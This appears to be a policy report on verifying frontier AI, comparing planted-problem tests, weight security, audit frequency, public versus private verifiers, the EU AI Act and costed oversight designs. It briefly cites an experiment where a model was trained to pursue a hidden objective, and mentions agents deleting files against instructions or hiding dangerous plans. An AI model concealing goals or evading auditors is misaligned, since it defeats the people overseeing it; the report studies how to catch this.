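A regulator can test verifiers without waiting for incidents by planting problems for them to find, much as American auditors sent rigged cars to garages. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an outside customer would, did not.

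Planted problems would reveal a careless verifier much faster than real catastrophes would. If a regulator planted ten, a verifier that normally finds 90% of such problems would have a 74% chance of finding at least nine, while one that finds half would have about a 1% chance. But planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, and verifiers could learn to look for the kinds the regulator tends to plant.

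### The risk of letting outsiders in

Car inspectors don't learn anything worth stealing, but a frontier AI verifier may need access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen, though they do not blame verifiers for those thefts.

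Suppose each verifier has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach, and a breach exposes every developer that verifier serves. If one verifier serves four developers, there is a 2% chance each year that all four are exposed. If each developer has its own verifier, the chance of at least one breach rises to almost 8%, but each breach exposes only one developer. If three verifiers each examine all four developers, the chance of at least one breach is about 6%, and any breach exposes all four. Having several verifiers examine every developer protects best against a mistaken verdict, but it is therefore among the worst arrangements for security, unless the verifiers can work without holding copies of the weights.

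Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored computers or work at the developer's offices. But a developer that hosts the tests might also watch them and train its model to pass them. Secure computing environments could protect both sides by hiding the weights from the verifier and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

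Verifiers can also limit what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive material limited to the people directly involved. A small verifier can do this, but every additional verifier has to do it equally well, and a developer that changes verifier shows its secrets to another group of people. Security is therefore a reason to have fewer verifiers and longer appointments, though a weaker one for reviews of a company's policies than for tests that require access to the weights.

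### A new model every ten weeks

In 2025 METR published evaluations that covered OpenAI models in January, February, April, August and November, an average of about ten weeks apart. A yearly audit in January would have missed the later models. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would do better, but a developer could still release two models between reports.

The risk from a model can change even if the model doesn't, for example when its developer lets it browse the internet, relaxes a filter or changes its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

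One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Governance and safety culture might need a deep review once or twice a year, while software would track everyday changes. A yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois can therefore still help check how a company makes decisions, even though models change too often for it to track.

This kind of work suits a verifier with a permanent presence inside the company better than one that competes for a new contract every year. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to private information, and more freedom over what it published, than outside evaluators had received before. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process as having "no established template", and the companies' staff had to put a lot of work into it. A new verifier would have to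 repeat some of that work. But rapid change also makes delays more harmful if a single public body has to approve each model in advance.

### Everyday harms, where a market can learn

Many AI failures are not catastrophic. An AI agent may delete a customer's files, leak private data or write faulty software. These failures happen often enough for verifiers to build up a track record.

Suppose each of two verifiers approves AI agents that carry out a million tasks a month. Agents approved by the careful verifier do noticeable damage in one task in 10,000, or about 100 times a month. Those approved by the careless verifier do so in two tasks in 10,000, or about 200 times a month. Chance would usually change these totals by only 10 or 15, so one month of reliable data would be enough to tell the verifiers apart.

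Customers also have a reason to care, since the damage often falls on them. A business that loses its files can switch to a product with a better certificate, much as someone who keeps kosher can choose food with a label they trust. Insurers can charge less for AI products that have passed a strict audit, because they would notice within a few years if the certificate didn't predict claims. Competing verifiers might do well here even if the developer chose and paid them. This supports Fathom's view that a marketplace suits voluntary verification of ordinary harms better than compulsory verification of catastrophic ones.

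Some everyday harms don't fit this pattern. The victim of a fake sexual image usually isn't a customer of the company whose model made it. A person who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot may like the product and give it a good review. Brundage and colleagues note that the frontier AI laws in California and New York leave out social harms like emotional dependence, so those laws would give a verifier no standard to apply. Frequent failures of either kind would help researchers compare verifiers, but customers would have little reason to choose the strict one.

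A verifier's record on ordinary failures is also some evidence of how it might handle the worst ones. If a verifier regularly misses agents that delete files against instructions, nobody should trust it to find an agent that hides a more dangerous plan. But a good record would be weaker evidence, because finding common faults doesn't require the same skills as judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

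## Ways to divide the work between public and private verifiers

A government can divide checks between public and private verifiers. It could test models for weapons risks itself and leave private auditors to check how companies manage those risks. Or it could let private firms do all the testing and have public staff repeat some of it. Researchers have proposed several divisions, and the EU has written one into law.

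### What nine industries suggest

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the checking in nine regulated fields. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is large online platforms in the EU.

Each check can be split into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies take part in all three for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly supervises them.

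Public bodies tend to do more when a check is what the study calls critical. Four things make it so: the risks are uncertain, a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the company's claims are expensive to verify, and the verifier sees sensitive information. From this pattern the study derives a procedure for deciding who should do each check:

1. Decide how critical the check is. If it is critical, a public body should do it, or appoint somebody who will. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
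2. If the check is less critical, ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large number of routine checks favours private auditors.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits those answers.

Under one division of the work, public bodies would take a direct part in testing AI models for national security risks, especially when tests need access to a model's internal workings or might reveal how to misuse it. Officials could work with government-appointed experts and the developer's senior staff. Private auditors could check a company's governance, most of its security and its models' scores on standard benchmarks, which need only an ordinary user's access. A public body would accredit these auditors and penalise bad work. All of these groups could help to invent new tests.

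Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes who does the checking in each industry, not how well they do it. They assume that a system works if the verifier suits the risk. Two of their cases show the danger of copying existing arrangements. They class aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the aviation agency had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. They score credit rating low for potential harm to outsiders, although inflated ratings helped cause a worldwide financial crisis. The score is low because they measured potential harm using an entry in Britain's national risk register about a technical failure at a large bank.

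AI's place among these industries is also unclear from the scores. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the factors in the study, credit rating scores 1.5, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be. That is a good reason to decide separately whether a public or private verifier should do each check, instead of looking for the industry that AI most resembles.

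According to the study, public bodies in several fields, including aviation and healthcare, learned from years of access to companies' information and wrote clearer guidelines, which over time let private auditors take on more of the work. A government that starts by leaving everything to private verifiers may never learn enough to supervise them.

### Hundreds of public testers

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to check AI if the risks stay high. They calculated the ratio of officials doing this work to revenue in several other industries, then applied each ratio to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The ratio for medical devices gives a staff of 100 to 200, the ratio for aviation 600 to 900, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000.

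Revenue is a poor guide to the workload, though. If five developers doubled their sales without releasing more models than before, this method would still double the number of testers.

The study's other estimate is based on how long eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits thought each task would take if AI proved to be high-risk. Having experts search one model for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of weapons, would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging the evidence from all the tests of a model would take another 3 to 20.

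Suppose a full test for one kind of risk takes 40 people one month, and five developers each release five models a year. Testing all 25 models for that risk would take 1,000 person-months, or about 83 people working full-time for a year. Covering four kinds of risk would take more than 330 people. An estimate in the hundreds is therefore plausible, although the experts gave their answers in 2024 and automation may have reduced the work since.

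Finding these people would be hard. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the nonprofits and government institutes that specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI together employed only a few hundred people. A new public body of the size Stein and colleagues have in mind would have to hire much of the existing field or train its own testers.

### Private auditors under a public inspector

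Brundage and colleagues want a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They point to the difficulty of hiring and the risk of concentrating power. They also argue that auditors need both expertise and sustained access to proprietary data and internal processes, and that most governments would struggle to combine the two.

But they don't trust private auditors to police themselves. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. The proposed "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit whose standards would need final government approval, would do much of this work. It could accredit auditors, fine them, withdraw their accreditation and refer serious violations for enforcement. As a nonprofit, it could pay staff more than a government agency.

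This body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. That would be a large improvement on the PCAOB's inspections, which rely mostly on the auditor's own files. It would also be expensive, because it would take many of the same scarce specialists as the original audit.

To make political capture harder, Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing the body's money from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. A significant share of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. These are sensible responses to the PCAOB's dependence on the SEC. But Congress is unlikely to let foreign governments help choose who can ban an American auditor. A more realistic version might have each country keep its own enforcement powers and share only the standards.

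The proposal does not settle who should pay the auditors. It called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having audited companies pay, but California's law, signed that September, still allows companies to pay their own auditors.

Robert Trager, a researcher at Oxford, contributed to both papers, and their proposals are closer than their emphasis suggests. Stein and colleagues would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms, and Brundage and colleagues accept that government institutes do valuable testing before release. The proposals differ mainly over who should lead the tests for the gravest risks. The need for secrecy is a reason for government to lead the tests for risks from nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks. That reason is weaker for loss of control over an AI system, because much of the expertise is in private organisations and little of it is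 classified.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and for AI systems with uses that the law considers high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text with this year's changes marked.

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then tell the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need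 the office's approval before they release a model, so the office isn't a single verifier in the way a drug regulator is.

Private evaluators also have a role in the EU. Its voluntary code of practice requires companies that sign it to obtain independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues. Many leading developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta had not.

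The Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when that power began. That is fewer than the 40 people who would spend a month on a single weapons test in the example above. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

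The Act mostly relies on companies to assess their own high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the company needs a certificate from a notified body of its choice unless it has fully applied official standards. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the checks that already apply to those products.

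The 2026 amendment also created something close to assigned verifiers for high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the job to a notified body. The company pays that body directly, but the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly.

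This resembles the reform in Gujarat, except that the law doesn't require a lottery, a flat fee or random re-checks. It also covers few systems, because it leaves out AI in regulated products and because most other high-risk systems don't need an outside assessment. If the Commission simply accepted the company's preferred notified body, the company could still shop for a lenient one.

Nobody can yet judge how well it works, because the amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act will take full effect only in 2028. It is unclear how many notified bodies have qualified under the Act. According to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, some countries have been late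 to appoint the authorities that designate these bodies. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

Each country designates its own notified bodies. Cyprus put one commissioner in charge of both approving them and supervising the market, while Finland divided the work among several authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). A weak national authority could therefore approve a lenient verifier whose certificates companies could use across the EU, as journalists found with the fake hip. But the Act lets the Commission investigate a notified body's competence and, if the national authority doesn't act, suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

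The threat to withdraw a notified body's designation is easier to carry out when there are several such bodies, because another can take responsibility for the systems the first one certified, with up to 12 months to reassess them.

But the certificates may suit slow-changing products better than AI. A certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years. A company needs a new assessment if it substantially changes the system. It doesn't need one for changes to a system that keeps learning, if it described those changes in advance.

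### One dangerous model under four designs

Suppose a developer has built a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and its safeguards fail too often to meet the legal standard. The government can block the release if the model fails its test. As before, each test takes 40 people one month, and five developers together release 25 models a year. Any competent test has a 10% chance of missing the danger.

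If each person costs $250,000 a year, one test costs about $830,000. The annual audit of each developer's practices takes 12 months of work and costs $250,000. Both workloads fall within the ranges Stein and colleagues report. The costs exclude computing.

If one public body did everything, a false pass could come from a flaw in its test, from politicians who wanted the model released, or from a tester who hoped to work for the developer. Nobody else would routinely examine the evidence, so the mistake might be discovered only through a whistleblower, a foreign institute or an attack. The developer would wait a month if enough testers were free. But a body with 40 testers could handle only 12 of the 25 models each year, so the queue would grow until the body hired more people or tested less carefully. It would need 83 testers to keep up, plus five people to audit company practices.

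If the developer could choose freely among licensed verifiers, it could raise the chance of a false pass. Buying a full test from each of three verifiers and keeping the best result would give this model a 27% chance of passing, as in the earlier example. That could take three months, so the developer would probably prefer to ask each verifier how it planned to test the model and hire the one with the easiest plan. The rejected verifiers might suspect why, but they wouldn't have seen enough to prove it. The government might receive the report, but without its own testers it would struggle to tell a careful test from a careless one. However, verifiers that want more business have a reason to hire enough staff to prevent a queue.

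The state could instead assign one of three licensed verifiers by lottery and have a public team repeat one test in five, chosen at random. The developer could no longer pick a lenient verifier, so a false pass would most likely come from an honest mistake or careless work. Re-checks would catch few of the honest mistakes. Even if the public team's errors were independent of the verifier's, re-checks would cut the chance of a false pass only from 10% to 8.2%, because four models in five would get no second test.

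Re-checks by the public team would do more to discourage carelessness. Each verifier would do about eight tests a year, so one that always skipped the difficult parts would have an 83% chance of at least one re-check that year. The public team would notice if its results kept differing from the verifier's, even if none of the models was dangerous.

If a test takes 40 people one month, repeating five such tests a year is only enough work for a team of 17, and that team would need more than two months for each one. Either the developer would have to wait for the re-check, or the government would have to let the developer release the model and then withdraw it if the re-check went badly. Waiting is safer for a weapons risk. The team could shorten the delay by repeating only the most revealing part of the test and by starting before the verifier had finished.

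The remaining design follows Stein and colleagues more closely. A public body tests the model for weapons risks, and a private auditor checks the company's practices. The public test could fail for the same reasons as under a single public body, but the auditor might notice the failure, for example by finding an internal experiment in the company's records that contradicts the government's verdict. That would help only if the law let the auditor report it to the public body.

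Dividing the work can also leave some risks unchecked. The public body might test the model only with its usual filters, while the auditor assumes the government is responsible for everything to do with weapons. If the company later relaxed a filter for some business customers, both might fail to check the change. A lenient auditor could also overlook poor security, and a thief might then copy the model and remove the safeguards the government had tested. The law would therefore need to make either the public body or the auditor responsible for safeguards after release.

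The private auditor would add no delay, because it could work between releases. But it would save the government little effort, because the audits of company practices need only five of the 88 people in the example and the weapons tests need the rest.

| Design | Chance that the dangerous model passes | Wait for a verdict | Public staff for tests and audits | Yearly cost of tests and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
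| One public body | 10% | One month, if fully staffed | 88 | $22 million |
| Free choice of licensed verifiers | 10%, or 27% if the developer can keep the best of three results | One to three months | None | $22 million, plus verifiers' profits and any extra tests |
| Assigned verifiers with random re-checks | 8.2% | One month, or more than two if a team of 17 repeats the full test | 17 | $26 million, plus verifiers' profits |
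| Public weapons test and private audit of practices | 10% | One month, if fully staffed | 83 | $22 million, plus auditors' profits |

The table leaves out the staff who would license and supervise private verifiers. It also assumes competent testing, so it understates the danger of a client or minister putting pressure on a verifier.

Cost is a weak reason to prefer one of these designs over another. The most expensive costs about $5 million a year per developer before profits, a tiny share of what the largest developers spend on AI. Skilled people are harder to find than money, and the designs that rely on public weapons tests need about five times as many skilled people in government as the design with random re-checks.

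Random re-checks could also cover a public body's tests. A laboratory under another department, or a private team with security clearances, could repeat one in five of them for about $4 million a year. The staff doing the re-checks would need a right to report their results to Congress. Otherwise, officials who wanted a model released could suppress both the original results and the re-checks.
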